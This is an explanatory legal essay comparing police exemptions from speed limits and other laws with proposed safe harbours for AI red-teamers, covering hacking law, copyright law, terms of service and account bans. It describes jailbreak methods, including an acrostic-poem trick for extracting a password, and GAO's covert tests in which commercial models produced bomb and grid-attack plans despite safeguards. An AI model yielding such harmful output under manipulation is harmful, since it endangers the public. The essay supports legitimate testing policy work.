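# Police exemptions from the law as a precedent for legal safe harbours for AI red-teamers

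## The basic concepts: red-teaming, safe harbours and police exemptions

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its flaws. Some of these attacks may break the law, or at least the contract under which the tester uses the system, even when the tester only wants to report the flaws. Many researchers have therefore asked for a safe harbour, which is a rule or promise that people will not be held liable for conduct that meets stated conditions.

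Police officers already have arrangements of roughly this sort. Specific rules let them speed to an emergency, buy drugs undercover or break into a suspect's computer. By analogy, if the law can let some people break defined rules to carry out a defined duty, it could do the same for people who test AI systems. Whether the analogy holds depends on the details of the police rules, which are narrower than they may look.

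### What red-teamers do

The term "red team" comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*. In computer security, it came to mean a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry, defines the AI version as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the term for tests of released systems by outsiders who may or may not have the developer's consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of the practice. For legal purposes,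 the disagreement over consent matters most, because a red team with the owner's permission faces much less legal risk.

Two sorts of test come up repeatedly. The first looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Suppose, for example, that a tester gives a chatbot a made-up password, "marigold", and tells it never to reveal the word. The chatbot refuses a direct request, so the tester asks for an eight-line poem about gardens in which the first letters of the lines spell the password. If the poem spells "marigold", the jailbreak has worked. The tester then repeats the request to see how often it works and sends the wording to the developer. This secret is worthless, so nobody is at risk. To test the safeguards that matter, a tester has to ask for things that would be harmful to have, and most of the legal trouble starts with those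 requests.

The other sort is the dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can help cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a harmless version, which involves no one else's computer, the tester takes a spare machine with no internet connection, leaves one known flaw in its software, stores a text file on it and asks the model to read the file without the login details. If the model succeeds, the tester tries a machine with a better-hidden flaw, and so on until the model fails. This gives a rough measure of the model's hacking skill.

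A capability test measures what a model can do, including what its safeguards normally block, so testers may want a version without them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models without guardrails between May and August 2025, as part of joint work on preventing biological misuse. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 directed government offices to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process falls under a voluntary testing scheme that the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, has described.

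A recent exercise by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, combined elements of both. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that its staff covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026. Two of the four produced information for building and detonating a vehicle bomb, and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got round them with common techniques. It then asked experts whether the plans would work. ABC News, in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), adds that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander and that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. The tests therefore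 show that such failures happen but give little idea of how often.

A private researcher repeating the exercise would be bound by the companies' terms of service, the contract that users accept to use the product. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) pointed out that company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security, which is close to what GAO did.

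### Three kinds of tester

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places testers on a spectrum of independence, from the developer's own staff, through testers the developer contracts, to independent outsiders.

Staff test their employer's systems on their employer's instructions. Contracted testers are more varied. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes people at outsourcing firms who evaluate generative AI systems built elsewhere. Other outsiders work by invitation or agreement. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. The US Commerce Department announced in May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted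 from US government website* (2026).

Entrants in public red-teaming contests are strangers to the developers, but the contest gives them permission within its rules, so legally they seem closer to contractors. For example, the security company Gray Swan offers $300,000 in prizes for ways of jailbreaking leading companies' models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

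Uninvited outsiders, such as academics, journalists and hobbyists, have no such permission. From the companies' point of view, GAO was in much the same position in its covert tests, though a federal agency presumably runs less legal risk than a graduate student. Longpre and colleagues give four reasons for wanting outside testers: there are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it, they bring expertise the company lacks, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly to new problems. They are also the most exposed testers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

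A developer can waive its own right to sue, but it cannot exempt anyone, even its own staff, from the criminal law. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting evidence of a flaw involving CSAM may be illegal. An employee who tests whether an image generator will produce CSAM faces the same problem as an outsider.

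### Five forms of protection

People use "safe harbour" loosely. HackerOne runs programmes through which companies receive reports of flaws from outside hackers. Its *Safe Harbor FAQ* applies the term to an organisation's statement that it considers good-faith security research authorised and will not take legal action over it. Others also use the term for statutes. "Good faith" broadly means acting for the stated protective purpose and taking care to avoid harm, though each law or policy has its own definition. "Authorisation" may come from a system's owner or from a public authority, with different effects.

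Protection can take five legal forms, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Form | Who grants it | Who must prove what | Whom it binds | How easily it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute | Depends on the country and court; in English magistrates' courts, the defendant must prove that it applies | Police, prosecutors and courts | With difficulty: someone must change the law, or let a temporary exemption lapse |
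| Defence | A legislature or the courts | The defendant must raise it and often prove it | The trial court; prosecutors may still bring a charge | With difficulty: new legislation or case law |
| Immunity | A legislature or the courts | The defendant claims it; the other side often has to show why it fails | Courts hearing the type of case it covers | With difficulty: new legislation or case law |
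| Non-prosecution policy | A prosecutor | No formal burden; the prosecutor decides whether the case fits | That prosecutor's own office | Easily: the prosecutor publishes a new policy |
| Contractual permission | The system's owner | The tester must be able to show compliance with the terms | The owner only | Easily: the owner changes the terms for future tests |

An **exemption** means that the prohibition does not apply, so the person commits no offence. For example, a police officer may be exempt from the speed limit on the way to an emergency. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says police drivers use legal exemptions every day and expects them to be able to justify what they did. In theory an exemption is stronger than a defence, because there is no offence to excuse, but in practice the difference can be small. Section 101 of the Magistrates'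 Courts Act 1980 puts the burden of proving any "exception, exemption, proviso, excuse or qualification" on the defendant who relies on it. Calling a protection for testers an "exemption" would therefore not by itself spare them from having to prove that it applies.

A **defence** allows someone who did the prohibited act to be acquitted. Police forensic examiners rely on one when they copy abuse images from a suspect's phone. Copying counts as making an indecent photograph under the Protection of Children Act 1978, but section 1B of that Act provides for acquittal if the defendant proves that the copying was necessary for investigating crime. Nobody expects an examiner to stand trial for this. A defence is less useful to a tester without the backing of a police force, because it takes effect only at trial, and the tester may already have been arrested, had a laptop seized and paid a lawyer.

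**Immunity** protects a person from being sued or prosecuted, whether or not they acted lawfully. When a driver sues a US police officer for damages over an unconstitutional car search, the officer can usually claim qualified immunity. The driver then generally has to show that earlier law had clearly established the right that the search violated. Qualified immunity covers only civil claims for damages, so the officer can still be prosecuted.

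Under a **non-prosecution policy**, the act remains an offence, but the prosecutor says in advance that charges are unlikely. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, has such a policy for police officers who commit driving offences on emergency calls. The Police Federation's *Driving operational police vehicles in response mode* (2021) quotes the CPS's view that prosecution is "very unlikely to be appropriate". The Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, still complained that its members were driving at risk of prosecution with little more than goodwill to protect them.

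The CPS did prosecute an officer who was driving to help a baby that had stopped breathing. He had his blue lights and siren on, but he went through two sets of red lights unsafely and at the second hit a motorcycle that had a green light, fatally injuring its passenger. The CPS announced his conviction in February 2026. The US Justice Department has a similar policy for security researchers, which since 2022 has said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

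Under **contractual permission**, the owner of a system allows certain testing and promises not to sue over it. Police powers do not rest on contracts, so there is no true police example. The closest is a search by consent, in which a householder lets an officer in without a warrant and can later ask the officer to leave. Contractual permission is the most common form of protection for AI testers. Its weakness is that the owner may also decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion over this in 2024. The owner's promise also covers only civil liability. Protection from criminal charges has to come from the state, through a statute or at least a published policy.

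None of the five necessarily keeps a tester's account open. A company could promise never to sue and still lock the tester out. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a separate technical safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to suspend or throttle the accounts of good-faith testers.

### A patchwork, and five questions to ask of it

Police are protected by specific rules, each of which lifts certain prohibitions for certain acts, rather than by a general licence to break the law. The rule that lets an officer speed does not cover buying drugs, and permission to buy drugs undercover does not cover hacking the dealer's phone. Even within a single activity, such as driving, the protection is partial. The UK government's *The Law, Guidance and Training Governing Police Pursuits* states that police are subject to the same offences of careless and dangerous driving as everyone else,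 despite their exemptions from other traffic rules. Since 2022, courts have compared trained police drivers with other trained police drivers, but the offences still apply.

"The police are allowed to do it" is too vague to serve as a precedent. A usable comparison must ask the same five questions of each rule: whom it covers, for what purpose, which laws it exempts them from, what it still forbids, and who checks compliance.

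England's exemption for emergency driving is fairly clear. It covers drivers on police business when keeping to the speed limit would hinder that business. It exempts them from the limit but not from the laws against careless and dangerous driving. Two bodies check how drivers use it: the Crown Prosecution Service, which decides whether to prosecute, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which can bring misconduct proceedings.

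An uninvited AI tester in the United States has much less protection. Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, but it covers a tester only where the company has adopted it. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers and that none contains a safe harbour even for ordinary security research done with an AI model's help.

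## What an AI red-teamer can be sued or prosecuted for

An uninvited tester in the United States faces three main sources of liability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The third is the developer's terms of service, which testers probably run into most often.

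The risk depends heavily on what the tester does. The four acts that come up most often are sending jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, evading a rate limit (a cap on a user's requests in a given time), and extracting data the developer wants to keep hidden, such as its standing instructions to the model.

| Act | CFAA | DMCA Section 1201 | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts from a valid account | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Usually a breach |
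| New account after a ban | Risky, especially after a personal written warning | Probably lawful | Usually a breach |
| Evading a rate limit | Unclear; risky if it disrupts the service | Unclear | Usually a breach |
| Extracting hidden data | Unclear | Unclear; risky if the tester breaks encryption or a login | Usually a breach |

Much of the CFAA column is inferred, because the leading cases are about scraping, shared logins and a police database rather than jailbreaks. Content that is illegal to create by any method, such as CSAM, is a separate problem.

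### Hacking law and unauthorised access

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress did not define the first phrase, but it defined the second as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. Roughly, the first phrase covers outsiders who break in, and the second covers insiders who go into areas closed to them. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the person acted for private financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.

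Companies can also sue under the CFAA, but in most cases only if the conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The cost of responding to an incident can count. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook met the threshold with the time its staff had spent investigating and dealing with the defendant. Courts may now be stricter. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised hate speech on the platform, and found on the CFAA claim that X had not alleged the technological kind of harm that counts as loss. The threshold does not protect testers from prosecution, since a prosecutor can bring the basic charge without proving any loss.

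The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases. Using permitted information for an improper purpose is not enough. Van Buren won as an ordinary computer user and did not rely on any police exemption, so an AI tester can rely on the ruling too.

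The view that ordinary prompting is already lawful rests largely on this case. A tester who enters a jailbreak through a valid account is allowed to use the system but is using it for a purpose the developer forbids, which looks a lot like what Van Buren did. The argument seems strong where the prompt only gets the model to write something it should have refused.

A tester's defence is weaker for data extraction. If a tester tricks a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions or another customer's file, a court might treat the developer's attempt to protect that information as a barrier that the tester got past. The Supreme Court's test for unauthorised access is whether the "gates" to a part of the computer are up or down, but the Court declined to decide whether a contract or policy can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Longpre and colleagues warn that the legal analysis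 of adversarial attacks on AI models is complicated.

In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's system. Prompt injection means writing inputs that override a model's instructions. The case was a dispute between competitors, not one about good-faith research, but a company could use the same legal theory against a researcher.

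*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), decided a year before *Van Buren*, involved conduct closer to what AI testers do. Academics wanted to create fake accounts on employment websites to find out whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited fake accounts, so the academics feared prosecution. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that merely breaching a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, and it dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not violate that law. The decision helps testers, but a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the academics had not been banned from the sites.

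### Access after a ban

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reached different outcomes in two cases about people who carried on after a company told them to stop.

Power Ventures, the defendant in the 2016 case, ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave it their logins. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter, though a breach of terms alone would not have been a violation. According to a summary on Mondaq, it made no difference that the users had shared their logins voluntarily.

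In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company kept scraping public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The court found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably did not apply, because anyone could view the pages without logging in and so there was no permission for LinkedIn to withdraw.

Most AI testers are closer to Power's position, because prominent models, unlike search engines, require an account, as Longpre and colleagues pointed out in 2024. How close depends on the kind of ban. If an automated system suspends an account and the tester signs up again the next day with another email address, the tester can argue that the company closed an account without banning the person. If the company's lawyer writes to the tester by name and the tester carries on through a colleague's account, the facts are very close to *Power Ventures*.

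*Van Buren* may help a tester who gets around rate limits by spreading requests over several accounts, because the tester gets only more of what every user is allowed to access. But the CFAA also makes it an offence to damage a computer intentionally, and damage includes making a service unavailable. Someone who deliberately overloads a small company's chatbot to see whether it fails could be liable under that provision.

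Testers can avoid most of these questions by running a downloaded model on their own machine, because they then access nobody else's computer. According to Longpre and colleagues, this is partly why so much red-teaming research used Meta's Llama models. A licence still applies, though, and Llama 2's ended if a user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation.

### Who "accesses" a site when an AI agent acts

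Testers often use scripts or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to send large numbers of prompts. If an agent accesses something it should not, the court has to decide whether it was the person who started the agent or the company that made it who accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to answer this question, in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026.

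Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to navigate. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray.

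Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a district court ordered the company to keep its assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission did not matter. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity's appeal, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that a broad reading of the CFAA would chill research and journalism.

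The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges read this to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one accessing Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for browsing with an AI assistant. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

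The ruling gives people who build automated testing tools a good argument that they are not liable under the CFAA for what users do with those tools. It helps the users less. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, points out that responsibility stays with the person running the tool, so a tester who has no permission to access a system does not gain it by sending an agent.

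Ropes & Gray warn that the toolmakers' protection might not apply where the AI company's own servers contact the target, as they probably would in a cloud-based testing service. The ruling was also preliminary. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim and sent the case back to the lower court.

The judges limited their decision to the CFAA and California's equivalent law, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries that if websites respond with stricter terms, users could incur serious liability simply by failing to check whether each site permits their visit.

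### Copyright law and the refused AI exemption

Section 1201 generally forbids people to bypass a technical control that limits access to a copyrighted work (Library of Congress, 2024). The software behind an AI model can be such a work, so a tester who bypasses a control on it may be liable without copying anything. Most cases would be civil, but Longpre and colleagues note that criminal liability can follow when someone acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

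Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the prohibition is harming lawful uses of a type of work, or is likely to within the next three years. Good-faith security researchers have had an exemption since 2015. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that this may not be enough for AI red-teamers, because they also test for things like discrimination and inaccuracy, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

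In 2023 a petitioner asked for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and the proposal later grew to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, supported it, as did a group of academics including several of Longpre's co-authors. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, also favoured one.

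The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, on the Register of Copyrights' advice. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and safety guidelines rather than technical locks. An exemption from Section 1201 would not have helped with those terms and guidelines. For example, it would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

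Some supporters nevertheless welcomed the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* finds two useful clarifications in the Register's full report, the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024): that jailbreak prompts and prompt injection do not by themselves violate Section 1201, and that opening a new account after a suspension does not either.

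Supporters had an obvious interest in reading the refusal favourably, but their reading fits the reasons for it. If researchers were not breaking technical locks, Section 1201 was not the obstacle to their work. However, the Register's opinion does not bind a court, and the qualifier "by themselves" means that a tester who cracks encryption or uses a stolen password before sending the prompt could still be liable.

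A new round is under way. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due on December 7. The U.S. Copyright Office's overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), does not list the classes, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption.

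The existing security exemption seems likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030.

### Terms of service and account bans

If ordinary prompting is lawful under both statutes, a tester's main remaining legal risk is being sued for breach of contract. This complicates the comparison with the police, whose exemptions mostly lift criminal prohibitions. A similar exemption for testers would leave the developer free to enforce its terms, unless the legislature also made those terms unenforceable against testers.

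Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of the work that had exposed flaws in their models, such as jailbreaking. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred users from evading rate limits and from bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking a model to get harmful outputs unless Anthropic had authorised it, and separately prohibited using another account to get round a ban. Google prohibited circumventing safety filters but could choose to make exceptions for educational and scientific purposes.

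A developer that sues for breach of contract generally has to prove its losses. These would usually be small if the tester reports a jailbreak and nobody misuses it. The consequences can be worse when the tester takes a lot of data. After hiQ's success on the CFAA, a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with an agreed judgment for $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on the conduct. hiQ had built a business on LinkedIn's data, so a researcher would probably face a much smaller claim. But researchers also use fake profiles, as *Sandvig* shows, and legal fees can ruin an individual even if the damages don't. Ropes & Gray add that website owners can sue for unfair competition or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case their servers.

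Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in its 2023 terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This threat of a lawsuit is a problem for a researcher testing whether the product reproduces copyrighted images, because the test may involve generating them.

In practice, developers rarely need to go to court, because they can close a red-teamer's account. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, tested Midjourney for what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It did not refund suspended subscriptions, and the costs soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

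A ban can also stop a researcher's unrelated work on the same model. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. These findings date from early 2024, and company policies have changed since.

### How far fear deters testers

The documented cases are mostly suspensions. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at four companies, and Boucher, an online trust and safety researcher, told the Copyright Office that a service he did not name had banned him for this kind of work. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions they knew of to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether those researchers had behaved responsibly.

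The lawsuits and prosecutions that AI red-teamers fear have mostly not happened. Longpre and colleagues do not describe any case in which an AI developer sued a good-faith tester. The nearest example they cite is OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT by paying someone to use prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, using examples in which the model reproduced its articles. OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of that suit, not in a hacking claim of its own. Still, a researcher without the *Times*'s lawyers could reasonably be alarmed that a leading developer described prompting as hacking.

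The fear also has some basis outside AI. Companies have threatened and sued security researchers under the CFAA, and social media companies have sent researchers cease-and-desist letters. These cases are weak evidence of what AI developers will do.

Measuring the effect on research is harder. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. Everyone in it had chosen to do safety research, so it left out people whom the legal risk had deterred entirely. That could make the problem look smaller than it is, but the participants were also arguing for a safe harbour and had reason to emphasise the obstacles.

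Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argues that the large number of signatories to an open letter calling for protection shows a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The signatures show that concern is widespread, but not how many projects people abandoned. A survey of researchers who considered testing a model and decided against it would be much more informative.

The deterrent also appears to be far from complete. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and they cite a long list of published attacks, including some that use less common languages or persuasion to get past safeguards. The effects they report are mostly changes in how researchers work. Many wait until someone else has tried a method without getting into trouble. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which delays public disclosure. Others choose milder tests, such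 as testing text instead of images, so the most serious flaws may get less attention than they should.

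## Police drivers: exemption from speed limits and traffic signals

An officer who is afraid of a speeding charge may arrive too late to help. Legislators in Britain and New York have therefore exempted police drivers from certain traffic rules, while keeping them liable for driving badly. The two systems differ in how badly an officer has to drive to be liable.

### The British rules

Section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* lifts the speed limit whenever keeping to it "would be likely to hinder" the police use of a vehicle. The same applies to fire and ambulance vehicles. The exemption depends on the journey rather than the driver's job. An officer who drives at 45 mph through a 30 mph zone to reach a burglary commits no speeding offence, but the limit applies if the same officer drives back to the station at 45 mph with nothing urgent to do.

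The only test in section 87 is whether the speed limit would get in the way of the job. In principle, the exemption could therefore cover driving to a report of a stolen bicycle as well as to a stabbing. The section does not mention emergencies, blue lights or a maximum speed, and it does not require the importance of the job to be weighed against the danger to other people. Police forces add their own restrictions. Gwent Police (2022), for example, let drivers with standard training exceed the limit by no more than 20 mph.

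The exemption can also cover people outside the emergency services. Since 2015 it has applied to vehicles that are not in use as ambulances but are responding to an emergency at the request of a National Health Service ambulance service. A volunteer could apparently qualify this way, which is somewhat relevant to AI testers because most of them hold no public office.

Section 87 requires high-speed training only for people driving for the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. Section 19 of the *Road Safety Act 2006* would require every driver using the exemption to have completed a training course or be taking one. The government has consulted on bringing section 19 into force but had not done so by August 2026.

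A separate rule, in the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, covers red lights. If the same hindrance test is met, a police driver may cross on red, but not in a way that is likely to endanger anyone or to make a driver with a green light brake or swerve to avoid an accident. The officer who was on his way to help a baby when he fatally injured a motorcycle passenger would have broken even this looser rule, because the motorcycle had a green light.

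### The trained-officer standard

Until 2022, courts decided whether a police officer had driven carelessly or dangerously by comparing the officer with a competent and careful ordinary driver. The Home Office explained in *Circular 009/2022* (2022) that this comparison took no account of officers' exemptions or extra training. An officer doing 60 mph in a 30 mph zone might be innocent of speeding but guilty of dangerous driving, because a careful ordinary motorist would not drive at that speed.

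The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* changed the standard for judging police driving. An officer now drives dangerously only if the driving falls far below the standard expected of a "competent and careful constable" with the same prescribed training, and if the danger would be obvious to such a constable. An officer drives carelessly if the driving falls below that standard. The change took effect on November 30, 2022, according to the College of Policing's *Police driving*.

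Training matters much more here than under section 87. An officer who has not completed the prescribed training keeps the exemption from the speed limit, but a court will judge the driving by the ordinary motorist's standard. The Avon & Somerset Police Federation, the local branch of the officers' staff association, warned about this in *Critically important police officers do not drive if they are not licensed* (2023) and urged chief constables to ensure their forces complied, so that officers would not be vulnerable to prosecution.

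### New York's list and the recklessness standard

Section 1104 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law lists what the driver of an emergency vehicle may do during an emergency operation, which includes chasing a suspected offender. The driver may:

- stop or park where others may not;
- pass a red light or stop sign, after slowing down as much as safety requires;
- exceed the speed limit, without endangering life or property;
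- disregard rules on turning and direction of travel.

Fire engines and ambulances must use lights and sirens to claim these privileges, but police cars do not have to, because officers may need to approach suspects without warning.

Drivers using these exemptions must still show "due regard for the safety of all persons", and the section does not protect them from the consequences of "reckless disregard for the safety of others". For years the state's courts disagreed about what an injured person had to prove. "Due regard" suggests that ordinary negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, is enough, while "reckless disregard" suggests that the driver's conduct must be much worse.

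The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, settled the question in *Saarinen v. Kerr* (1994). One night in 1988, an officer in the village of Massena saw a van skid round a corner and run a stop sign. He chased it for a minute or two, reaching about 60 mph on a wet road with a 35 mph limit. The van's driver, who had been drinking, hit Vicky Saarinen's car and seriously injured her. She sued the village as the officer's employer.

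The court rejected her claim against the village. To win, she had to show that the officer had intentionally done something unreasonable despite a known or obvious risk that made harm highly probable, and that he was consciously indifferent to the outcome. A lapse of judgment was not enough. The judges worried that liability for misjudgments could deter officers from acting decisively to save lives or catch criminals. AI researchers similarly argue that legal risk deters useful testing.

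In *Kabir v County of Monroe*, Judge Read (2011) later held for a four-to-three majority of the court that this lenient recklessness standard applies only to the acts that section 1104 lists. In 2004 a sheriff's deputy, John DiDomenico, was driving to back up a colleague at a burglary alarm, at 25 to 30 mph in a 40 mph zone, with his lights and siren off. He looked down at his computer terminal for two or three seconds to find the cross streets, and ran into the back of Yasmin Kabir's car. Section 1104 does not list looking at a screen, so Kabir had to prove only ordinary negligence, and she won on liability.

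Judge Graffeo, dissenting, thought this perverse, because DiDomenico might have had more protection if he had been running a red light or driving one mile an hour over the limit than he got for obeying the rules. She predicted that injured people would argue that the officer had driven lawfully, while officers would stress every traffic rule they had broken. The result is odd, but the majority's reading still seems better, because the legislature had decided that officers sometimes need to speed or cross on red and had made no such decision about reading a screen in traffic.

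For listed acts, the standard is hard for victims to meet. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote the court's latest ruling on it, *Granath v Monroe County*. A deputy had crossed on red and collided with Gary and Lorraine Granath's car. The court assumed in the Granaths' favour that she had used neither siren nor horn and had not seen traffic coming from her right. But she had stopped, switched on her emergency lights and waited for traffic from the other side to yield. The court found that this was not reckless and upheld the dismissal of the claim without a trial. Testimony that she had broken her department's rules did not help the Granaths, because internal rules that go beyond the legal standard cannot create liability. One dissenting judge would have left the question of recklessness to a jury.

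Some claims succeed. In 1994 the court upheld a verdict against a fire-truck driver who had accelerated through a red light without noticing it or using his siren. Claims over chases can also survive an attempt to dismiss them. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Questions of Fact Whether Defendant Police Officer Acted With “Reckless Disregard”* (2025), an appeals court refused to throw out a suit by a police officer whose patrol car was hit by a car that an officer from another village was chasing.

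### Deaths in police pursuits

The Independent Office for Police Conduct's *Road traffic fatalities* counts 15 deaths in police-related road incidents in England and Wales in 2025/26. Eleven followed pursuits. Eight of these were people in the fleeing vehicles, and the other three were a moped rider and two pedestrians who were not involved in the chase. Police vehicles on emergency calls also hit and killed two pedestrians, bringing the number of uninvolved people killed to five.

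The total was well below the previous year's 26 and the 11-year average of 29, but the numbers are small and fluctuate from year to year. They do not include a later crash on the A66, which followed a pursuit in Cleveland and killed seven people, two of them police officers (Police Professional, *IOPC investigates after man dies following Warwickshire police pursuit*).

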